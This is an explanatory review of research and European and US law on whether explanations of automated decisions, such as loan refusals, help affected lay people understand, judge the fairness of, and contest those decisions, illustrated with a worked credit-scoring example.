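# Do AI explanations help affected lay people understand and contest decisions?

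## What is an explanation of an automated decision meant to do for the person affected?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or largely determines, by applying a rule to data about a person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and public bodies to award benefits. Often a machine learning program derives the rule from thousands of past cases, and the result can be too complex for even its builders to read directly. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods for describing how such a system arrived at an output. The person affected receives an explanation, perhaps as a sentence in a refusal letter or a chart on a screen.

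The usual argument for giving people explanations is that someone who learns why a bank turned her down can judge whether the reasons are good and, if they are bad, raise them with the bank, a regulator or a court. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that researchers often cite this aim as a central motivation of explainable AI (XAI), but that very few technical papers discuss contesting decisions in any detail. An explanation could fail to help in several ways. For example, the applicant may misread it, or she may find a real mistake and have nobody to report it to.

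Researchers often study AI users rather than decision subjects, the people whom decisions are about. An AI user receives an AI output as advice and may follow or reject it, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis. A good explanation helps her choose whether to rely on the output or on her own judgement. A decision subject cannot simply ignore the decision, since an applicant who finds a loan refusal unconvincing still has no loan. Someone else has already made the choice, so an explanation can only help the subject accept the result, try again or object. A single case can involve both positions, as when a loan officer who sees a score and may overrule it is the AI user and the applicant is the decision subject.

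### One refusal and its explanations

Suppose a lender scores every applicant by the same rule, with income and debt in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 15:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.2 × debt

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 15 − 2 = 13, and the lender refuses her. Real credit models use far more than two inputs and combine them in more complicated ways, but a reader can check every explanation of this one by hand.

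A feature attribution gives the amount by which each input raised or lowered the result relative to a reference point, often the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, and so scores 0.5 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 19. The refused applicant scores 6 points lower. Her income is 10 below average, which lowers her score by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, and her debt is 5 above average, which lowers it by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. The attribution is therefore −5 for income and −1 for debt, which together account for the 6-point gap.

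SHAP, a well-known attribution method, works in this additive way. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing joint earnings among several players, and treats the inputs as the players. For a rule that only adds and subtracts, SHAP's standard form gives the same −5 and −1. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP in a study of credit explanations, discussed in the last part of this section.

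An attribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The attribution above explains the 6-point gap between the applicant and the average, although she needed only 2 more points to get the loan. The lender could instead compare her with someone who has the same income of 30 but no debt, and who scores exactly 15 and gets the loan. The attribution is then income 0 and debt −2, which makes debt the entire reason for the gap. Both attributions are correct, but an applicant who does not know which comparison the lender used could draw opposite lessons from them.

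A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of 34 and her debt still at 10, since 17 − 2 = 15, with a debt of 0 and her income still at 30, or with an income of 32 and a debt of 5. Many other combinations would also have worked, so software that generates counterfactuals needs a way to choose among them. State and colleagues use a closely related type, the contrastive explanation, which presents a similar case with the opposite outcome, such as an applicant with the same debt and an income of 34 who got the loan.

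An explanation can also describe the system without saying how it reached the result. A purpose explanation states only what the system is for: "We use a score so that we lend to people who are likely to repay." This is equally true of every applicant, so a rejected applicant can't work out from it why they were refused. Official guidance nevertheless recommends something similar. State and colleagues quote an example from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data-protection authorities, in which a lender explains that credit scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions". Under the guidance, the lender should also explain the score and its rationale.

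None of these is a justification, meaning a reason why a decision is right under some rule or norm. "Income −5, debt −1" describes how the score came to be 13. Whether a lender should refuse people who score 13 is a separate question that depends partly on how often such people fail to repay.

### What studies count as success

An experiment on explanations has to measure something, and researchers have chosen quite different things.

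| Outcome | What it means | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding | Performance on a test, such as predicting what the system will decide | She predicts correctly that an income of 36 with a debt of 10, which scores 16, leads to approval |
| Perceived understanding | How well people say they understand | She agrees that she knows why the lender refused her |
| Trust | How far people believe they can depend on the system | She would let the same system assess her again |
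| Perceived fairness | How fair people judge the decision or the procedure to be | She rates the refusal as fair |
| Overreliance | Accepting an AI output when it is wrong | A loan officer confirms a refusal that rests on a wrong debt figure |
| Recourse | Changing one's circumstances or application to get a different result, taking the decision as correct | She raises her income to 34 and applies again |
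| Contestation | Arguing that the decision was wrong and should be reversed | She proves that the debt figure is wrong and asks the lender to reverse the refusal |

These need not rise and fall together, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the applicant paid off her debt last year and the lender's file is out of date. Her true score is 15, and under the lender's own rule she should have the loan. The lender writes to her, "With an income of 34 you would have been approved." The letter accurately describes what the system did with the file. She may well feel that she understands it, think the rule reasonable and set about earning more. A study that measured perceived understanding, fairness or recourse would record a success, even though she was working towards a loan she already qualified for. If the lender had sent the other counterfactual, that a debt of 0 would have been enough,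 she would have spotted the mistake at once.

This makes trust and perceived fairness awkward measures, since higher ratings are welcome when the decision was sound but make an error less likely to be discovered when it was wrong. Feeling that one understands a decision is also different from being able to predict decisions or obtain a better one. After reading the purpose explanation, an applicant may report that she understands but be unable to say what the lender would do with an income of 36. Another may know the formula and predict every case correctly but have no way to earn 4,000 euros more. A third could reach an income of 34 because the letter named that figure, and get the loan without learning that debt counted.

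Overreliance applies to people who use an AI system, because it presupposes a choice between accepting an output and rejecting it. The nearest equivalent for a person affected by a decision is to believe a wrong refusal and not contest it. The two are similar, but an experiment in which people can overrule a system's advice does not directly measure what people do after a bank turns them down.

Recourse and contestation are the easiest pair to confuse because the applicant wants the loan in both cases. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse takes the decision as valid, and the advice should ideally change the applicant's circumstances so that she both gets the loan and repays it. An applicant who contests the decision suspects that it was mistaken (the paper formally defines when it is) and looks for evidence that she would have repaid the loan without changing anything. "Earn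 34" is sensible advice for recourse, but it doesn't help her show that the decision was wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) develops the difference further with another refused loan applicant, who is told that her credit history is too short and her debts too high for her income. To challenge that, she would have to check the data, test whether different figures would change the outcome and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The lender's reasons don't enable her to do any of this. Stewart lists five obstacles to a challenge, and an explanation removes only the first, which is not knowing the reasons. A person may also lack the evidence to check the reasons, have nowhere to take her evidence, face an appeal body that has no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected.

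Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. Challengers who obtained at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart concedes that disputes that reach a court or regulator are a selected group. Only 11 cases involved no access, and a single researcher did all the coding. The figures fit the claim that reasons without evidence do little to help a challenger succeed, but they cannot show how much an ordinary applicant would gain from access.

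### What the law promises

European law ties explanation to contestation more closely than to any of the other outcomes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but not in Article 22 itself. State and colleagues describe the intense academic debate that followed over whether a right to an explanation existed. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information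 about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that debate. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her not creditworthy. The information the company later gave her indicated very good credit standing. The Court held that Article 15 contains a genuine right to an explanation, and that its main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it effectively. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that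 the person must be able to understand how the company used the data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation may conceal an error in the data. The applicant with the outdated file could be told that "an income of 34" would have changed the result, which meets the Court's description but doesn't reveal the error. Under the judgment, she could check her data through the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15, but she would have to obtain her file as well as the explanation and notice the debt of 10 herself. She could also direct her request at a company other than the lender. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much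 information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation, though it has so far had little practical effect. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person may ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit assessment counts as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions in which a human took the final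 step, but it applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). But the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk have been postponed to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Until then, no system has the high-risk status that triggers the right. While the postponement was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) concluded that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in June 2026, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.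 A private lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation of it.

In the United States, the duties come from consumer-credit law. Stewart cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies to disclose adverse actions and provide a way to dispute them, and similar protections in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In Stewart's example, the applicant receives a short list of reasons. For the worked example, that list might read "income too low, debt too high", without the 34 or the 0 she would need to see how far off she was, or the debt figure she would need to catch a mistake.

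State and colleagues examined whether current XAI methods can meet the GDPR's requirements. They built a credit case, produced SHAP and contrastive explanations of it, and showed these to specialists in law and AI, collecting nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The specialists found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The group was small and hand-picked, but its members were probably better able than most loan applicants to understand the explanations.

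## Do explanations help lay people understand how a decision was made?

Explanations usually make lay people feel that they understand a system better, but are much less certain to help them predict what it will do. Their effect on prediction depends on the kind of display and the questions in the test.

### How researchers test understanding

The standard test is forward simulation, in which a participant sees a new case and predicts the system's output. For example, a participant might predict what the lender in the worked example would do with an income of 36. In counterfactual simulation, the participant has to change an input to flip the decision, for instance by raising an income of 30 to 34.

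*Rules or Weights?* (2026), a comparison of explanation types, uses both tests and distinguishes predictions that match the AI from predictions that match the simpler model behind the explanation. This matters because many explanations describe a simplified stand-in for the real system. Where the two differ, even an applicant who follows the explanation perfectly will get the system wrong. Researchers call the match between an explanation and whatever actually produced the output its faithfulness.

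Nobody can simulate a very large model in their head, so researchers often give study participants easier tasks. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, describes several such tasks. Participants may have to name the inputs the system uses, say whether raising one input would raise or lower the result, or pick the highest-scoring case from a short list.

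People can answer a question about a decision correctly without having learned anything from the explanation. Most people would guess, for example, that a higher income helps a loan application. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) hid the names of some inputs so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Participants had to say how raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would change an applicant's chances.

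Perceived understanding takes far less effort to measure. Cheng and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed with the statement "I understand the admission algorithm". But such a question has no wrong answer. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues on the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of laypeople to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Participants rated their own understanding lower when they had to apply what they thought they had understood.

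Average scores alone can't show whether people are overconfident. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, 271 people averaged 0.72 out of 1 on a test and rated their understanding at 5.5 out of 7. The two scales differ, so we can't tell whether 5.5 is too high for 0.72. It is more informative to compare how much each measure changes when researchers add an explanation.

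### Letting people try the system out

Cheng and colleagues made that comparison with a model that sorted applicants to an American master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The model added up weighted attributes such as test scores and grades, like a longer version of the loan rule. The researchers recruited 202 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of five web pages. They analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check.

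The control page only listed the attributes. The other four pages were either "white-box", with a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, or "black-box", with only the applicant's details and the outcome. Each was also either interactive, so people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, or static, so they could only browse fixed profiles. Everyone took a 12-question quiz, with a bonus payment for correct answers.

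| Page | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

People who used interactive pages answered about two more questions correctly than those who used static ones, but took nearly five minutes longer. The white-box chart added about one correct answer and did not reliably add time. People who saw the static black-box page, which comes closest to seeing a set of other people's decisions, did not reliably score higher than those who saw the bare list. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, on a model much simpler than most commercial ones.

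Unexpectedly, the chart raised people's quiz scores but not their ratings of their own understanding, so they had learned more than they realized. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart also showed people how complicated the model was, or that the extra mental effort lowered their confidence.

Participants' trust did not change. Some wrote that they disliked the idea of a machine deciding on admissions, however well it worked, and others wanted the chance to argue their case to a person. Understanding the model better did not address either objection.

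Participants may have had the interactive pages open during the quiz, since Cheng and colleagues describe the recorded time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If so, they could have found some answers by trying out the relevant change on the page, which is useful but doesn't require understanding the model. Refused applicants can seldom do this, because few lenders provide a working copy of their scoring system.

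### Learning from explanations of single cases

A refusal letter explains one decision, and the reader has to work out any general pattern from it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They asked 236 Mechanical Turk participants to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw either no explanation, SHAP feature attributions, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation.

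A point counterfactual gives a single alternative, like "an income of 34 would have been enough". An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input. For the refused loan applicant, it might be "with an income between 35 and 38 and a debt between 8 and 12, you would have been approved". This holds even in the worst case, because an income of 35 and a debt of 12 score 15.1. In the experiment, both kinds described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less. Each participant saw only one type of explanation throughout, so the comparisons are between different groups of people. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the design within-subjects, which would normally mean that everyone saw every type.

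The experiment had three stages:

1. In 20 rounds, participants saw a house's features, the AI's estimate and the explanation, and then guessed the true price.
2. In another 20 rounds, they saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the AI's estimate. Afterwards they saw the correct figures and the explanation.
3. In 30 final rounds, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should make the estimate, with a chance of a £50 gift card that depended on accuracy. Half of these rounds hid three of the ten features.

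In the first stage, people with interval counterfactuals guessed the true price slightly more accurately than people with no explanation, by around a sixth of a standard deviation. Feature attributions and point counterfactuals did not reliably help. In the third stage, the interval group also handed the decision to the AI more often than the control group did, but only when all the features were visible. Röber and colleagues call handing over the decision "demonstrated trust".

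Only the interval group differed reliably from the control group, and the three types of explanation did not differ reliably from one another. These results are too weak to support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior. The first stage is also an odd test of understanding, because participants could see the AI's estimate, which was usually better than their own guesses, and could do well by staying close to it. People who were later more willing to leave the estimate to the AI may have done this.

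The second stage was a proper forward simulation, in which people had to predict the AI's estimate. None of the explanations helped them do this, even though they had already seen 20 explained cases and were getting feedback on each new one. A person refused a loan typically has only one case to learn from and gets no feedback.

The wider literature is similarly mixed. Rong and colleagues list studies that compared explanations with no explanation. For perceived understanding, eight papers found an improvement and three did not. For objective understanding, eight papers found an improvement and seven found no effect, a negative effect or a mixture. Four papers are counted in both of these groups because their results varied by method or task. These counts ignore the size and quality of the studies, but improvement was more consistent for perceived understanding than for objective understanding.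 Some of the variation comes from the type of data. In a study by Hase and Bansal that the survey covers, LIME, another feature-attribution method, improved people's predictions for data in tables but not for text. That is mildly encouraging for loans and benefits, where the data are mostly in tables.

Newer studies don't share an objective test of understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, finds that studies of non-experts typically measure how well participants perform a task, whether they trust the model when they should, or how much they report understanding and trusting it. None of these measures necessarily requires participants to show that they understand how the system decides.

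### Feeling informed and being informed

Charts and tables put many readers off, and a language model can now turn them into fluent prose at almost no cost. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied how adding such prose affects people's ratings of explanatory charts. They took charts for seven AI systems, including a credit-risk model and one that predicts heart attacks, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a short text for each. Then 128 people recruited through the research platform Prolific rated all seven charts twice, with and without the text, in random order.

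With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. An earlier round with 63 other people and an older model, GPT-4o, found slightly larger gains. People whose perceived understanding rose most also gained most in trust, and in the statistical analysis perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust.

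Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the models better. Participants did not have to make predictions, find errors or decide whether to rely on an output. The researchers acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand the charts, or just sounded logical enough to make them think they did. A fluent but incorrect text might have raised the ratings just as much.

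Two details make the illusion harder to rule out. The language model's instructions were to mention how the explanation helps real users and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. The text for a factory inspection system included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Reading that may well lead someone to trust the system more without understanding any better how it works. Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text than on pages without it, even though they had six extra passages to read, and that difference is small enough to be chance.

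An earlier experiment gives some reason for caution about prose explanations. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people saw explanations in ordinary language from a system that answers questions about pictures. They had difficulty using these explanations to judge accurately what the system could and couldn't do, even in a deliberately simple case.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, measured both perceived and actual understanding in the same people. Their 410 participants were human-resources managers in Germany, who are users of AI rather than the job applicants being ranked. Each manager first judged a plain dashboard that ranked applicants, then a version that added either the important features, a what-if counterfactual or a list of the ranking criteria. They rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible, useful and actionable each dashboard was.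 They also answered five factual questions about it, with "you can't tell" as a possible answer.

All three explanations raised the ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but test scores mostly did not rise. Showing managers the ranking criteria lowered their average test score from around 2.6 to around 2.1 out of 5, whatever their level of AI literacy. The counterfactual lowered the average score of managers with low AI literacy from 2.93 to 2.36 and made no reliable difference to the rest.

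The only gain was among managers with high AI literacy who saw the important features, and it was large, from 1.98 to 3.35. But these managers started unusually low, below comparable managers in the other two groups, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect a quirk of the sample. Everyone also saw the plain dashboard first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second score. Neither problem explains why ratings rose while scores fell for the same dashboard.

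A general list of ranking criteria left these managers more satisfied but less accurate. This is the most worrying result for someone who has been refused a job or a loan, because organisations can easily supply such a list.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can read an explanation correctly and still form a false belief about the system. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards and had no training in machine learning. Each studied explanations of why an AI system had given Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit, a score of 31. The interviewers then asked four questions about each explanation, not all of which could be answered from it.

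All nine participants correctly understood the information in the explanations. For example, they knew that a negative number in a feature attribution meant that the input had lowered Alex's score. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed, and answered from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

Four of the nine thought the attribution showed how the score would change if an input changed. One reasoned that the three inputs with negative numbers must be too low, so Alex should raise them. This works for the refused loan applicant's income, but her debt also counted against her, and raising it would lower her score further. A model might also give lower scores to people with very few credit accounts and to people with very many. If an applicant's number of accounts counted against her, she couldn't tell from the attribution whether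 to open or close one.

Seven made a different mistake with the counterfactual explanation, assuming that the inputs it changed had mattered most. The refused loan applicant could make the same mistake. If she learned that she would have got the loan with a debt of 0, she might decide that debt was her main problem. But compared with the average applicant, her income lowered her score by 5 points and her debt lowered it by only 1.

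More information did not reliably correct these beliefs. When the nine saw all the explanations side by side, several stuck with the one they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations often failed to correct the original mistake, because it never told them what was wrong with their first inference. A preliminary experiment in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) likewise found no advantage for a conversational assistant over a fixed list of questions and answers on any of three performance measures.

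Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first explains why an explanation can't support a conclusion, then offers an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. An ordinary decision letter could include a similar warning, such as "This does not mean that debt was the main reason."

Self-ratings are least trustworthy in this situation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations that participants rated easiest were ones whose stated content they understood well but whose unstated limits they understood poorly. If an organisation chose its explanations by asking customers which were clear, it would tend to pick ones that customers over-interpret.

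Counterfactuals, which many researchers recommend for their simplicity, scored poorly on perceived clarity in the same study. People who assessed loans in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) also reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones.

### Which lay people took part

Most of these participants were better educated than the public. Nearly all of Röber and colleagues' participants had a university degree, as did about nine in ten of Truss and colleagues'. In the latter study, 59% said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, which is hard to believe of ordinary members of the public. Only 75 of its 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, although the results were much the same for those 75 alone. Cheng and colleagues' sample was closer to a lay one, since 70% reported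 little or no knowledge of algorithms.

In the admissions experiment, people with a bachelor's degree got about one more quiz question right, but the displays did not help them noticeably more or less than they helped others. Participants who rated their technical literacy higher also rated their own understanding higher, but they did not score higher. Similarly, Kalff and Simbeck found that the managers who considered themselves most AI-literate scored lowest on the plain dashboard in all three groups.

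The evidence conflicts on who gains most from an explanation. Among the managers, only those with medium or high AI literacy gave reliably better ratings when they had an explanation. Truss and colleagues, however, found the largest gains in perceived understanding among people who rarely used explainable-AI tools. The difference may come from the materials. Truss and colleagues provided a written guide to a chart, which helps most when the chart is unfamiliar, whereas the managers got extra dashboard elements with no guide. None of the four experiments reports testing numeracy, so they can't show whether people who struggle with numbers benefit less from a list of weights or a range of incomes.

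Almost none of the participants in these studies had a decision of their own at stake. Xuan and colleagues' nine interviewees had all applied for credit cards, but they studied Alex's application rather than their own. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), a study about public employment services, recruited 30 people from two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment agency. Only 5 of them were looking for work.

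## Do explanations make a decision seem fairer and more trustworthy to the person affected?

People who imagine being refused usually rate the decision as fairer when it comes with an explanation, especially one about the individual case. But an explanation with almost no content can also raise the rating, and researchers have rarely checked whether explanations help people tell fair decisions from unfair ones.

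### Procedural and informational justice

These studies take their measures from psychology, where researchers have long found that people can think a decision just even when it goes against them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, describe four aspects of that judgement. Procedural justice is the fairness of the process and reasoning behind a decision. Informational justice is whether the explanation is candid, thorough and suited to the person who receives it. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, and interactional justice concerns whether decision-makers treat people with dignity and respect.

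The refused loan applicant would judge procedural justice by whether the lender applies one rule to everyone, uses accurate figures and corrects its mistakes. She would judge informational justice by the letter explaining the refusal. Without a thorough letter, she would also struggle to judge procedural justice, because she would have little idea what the procedure was.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) identify voice (the chance to put one's own side) and an open justification of the decision as two things that make a procedure seem fair. Losers want a justification more than winners do, and accept it more readily if it is specific and seems sincere. Research in this tradition measures what people experience as fair, not whether they are right.

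### Specific reasons and empty ones

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed decisions by public authorities to 4,250 people in Germany, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three applicants: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applying for a master's programme in psychology. Half the participants saw decisions signed by an official, while the other half were told that the decisions were entirely automated.

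Each participant also saw one of five kinds of reason, the same kind in all three cases. In the daycare case, the first version of the mother's letter contained only the refusal. The second added that the authority followed the "applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful refusal. The third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The last two gave this rule and applied it to her case, either with a cause (the centres she had named were full) or with a counterfactual (she could have been offered a place if she had considered centres further away).

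Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, both on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much higher this average was than for a letter without a reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
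| General rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case had by far the largest effect, and they helped automated decisions most. People rated automated decisions more than half a point below human ones when they got no reason, but about 0.2 points below when they got an individual reason. Whether the reason was a cause or a counterfactual made no reliable difference overall, although people preferred the cause in the daycare case.

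The empty sentence told applicants nothing about their case, yet it raised perceived fairness about half as much as an individual reason did for human decisions, and about a quarter as much for automated ones. When a human had decided on the master's application, the empty sentence did as well as the individual reasons and better than the general rule alone. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule's length was partly responsible, because it was much longer than in the other two cases. The empty sentence made no reliable difference when a human had decided on the asylum seeker's request.

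Participants' ratings of the outcome and of the treatment were also strongly correlated (0.88). They may have had one general impression of fairness and reported it twice, so it is hard to tell whether reasons changed their view of the procedure in particular.

In a smaller experiment, Langer and Valera (*Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*) asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. A little over half had applied for a bank loan in real life. Participants read five refusal letters in random order and rated each bank on five-point scales.

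One letter gave no explanation. Two named a single problem, either "insufficient monthly income" or an insufficient bank balance. Another two advised the applicant that she would have a higher chance of approval if she had 10% more income or asked for a 10% smaller loan.

Giving any explanation, rather than none, raised perceived fairness from about 2.1 to 3.1 and informational justice from 1.7 to 3.1. Giving advice raised ratings more than naming a problem did, but only by about 0.3 points for fairness and 0.1 for procedural justice. Averaged over the five refusal letters, all these ratings were slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

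Advice that was easier to follow did not always improve people's opinion of the bank. Participants found it easier to ask for a smaller loan than to earn more, but they found the bank that suggested a smaller loan less attractive, presumably because they had imagined needing the full amount.

The design probably exaggerates the differences. Everyone saw all five letters, so they could compare the one without reasons with four that had them, whereas most applicants see one letter at a time. The advice also gave more information than just naming a problem, and Langer and Valera acknowledge that people may have liked it because they felt they understood more. Neither letter that named a problem gave any amounts, so the experiment can't show how advice would compare with a full feature attribution such as "income −5, debt −1".

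### Explanations and other safeguards

A lender could also try to make refusals seem fairer by having staff check them or by allowing appeals. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested all of these together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had refused. The researchers varied four things independently:

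- **Explanation.** Some participants saw a feature attribution and counterfactuals. The rest saw only a list of the information that Kim had provided.
- **Human oversight.** Either the process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked decisions when the system's confidence was low.
- **Appeal.** Kim had no appeal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide again.
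- **Purpose.** The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations clearly raised informational fairness but had at most a partial effect on procedural fairness, mainly by making the process seem more consistent. The right to appeal clearly raised procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and further statistical tests gave moderate evidence that it had none. In an exploratory analysis, oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

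Procedural fairness predicted people's overall fairness ratings much more strongly than informational fairness did, with coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27. Explanations mostly improved ratings of informational fairness, while appeals mostly improved ratings of procedural fairness. This suggests that a lender who wants to seem fair would gain more from offering an appeal than from writing a better letter, although the ratings were only correlated, so the coefficients don't prove that better procedures caused higher overall ratings.

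People were dissatisfied with Kim's chance to be heard even when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated it −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could object to the original decision and −0.65 if a new person would decide.

Chen and colleagues tested how people respond to being told that a decision is transparent, without showing them the reasons for it. In two experiments with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans, participants read about John, who lost a case decided by either a human or an algorithm. In the first experiment, he was seeking a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case. Some participants were told that the reasoning followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted, but they didn't see the flowchart. Others were told that the process was too complex to describe simply.

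Merely promising understandable reasoning raised perceived procedural fairness by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in both experiments. A hearing raised it by about the same amount. Replacing a human decision-maker with an algorithm lowered it by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. As a result, people in the second experiment thought an algorithm with both a hearing and the promise of understandable reasoning was about as fair as a human with neither.

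Unlike in the German experiment, transparency did not help the algorithm more than it helped the human. The German participants read actual reasons, and a reason about a person's own case may counter the suspicion that a machine has ignored the details. Chen and colleagues' analysis of why people thought the algorithm less fair gives this idea some support. Beliefs about its accuracy and thoroughness accounted for 29% and 27% of the difference, while John's sense of having a voice accounted for only 2%. The analysis rests on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm, but it suggests that participants cared a good deal about whether the decision was right.

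### Does the style of explanation matter?

The experiments by Binns and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They wrote cases about loans, promotions at work, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all of which ended badly for the person concerned. They then compared four explanation styles:

- a feature attribution;
- a counterfactual;
- a similar past customer and what became of them;
- statistics about people with the same characteristics, such as the share of women who qualified.

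In the main online experiment, 325 people in Britain each saw 12 cases, either all with the same one of these styles or all with no explanation. The style made little difference, though it affected whether people thought the system used appropriate factors and, in the loan cases only, whether they thought the process was fair. The case itself mattered more. The researchers had already dropped a fifth situation, in which an airline chose passengers to remove from an overbooked flight, because almost everyone in an earlier round of interviews thought it very unfair.

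Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and this time the style affected their ratings. They rated the comparison with a past customer lowest, especially relative to the counterfactual. One interviewee had objected that one employee's poor performance didn't mean another would perform badly too.

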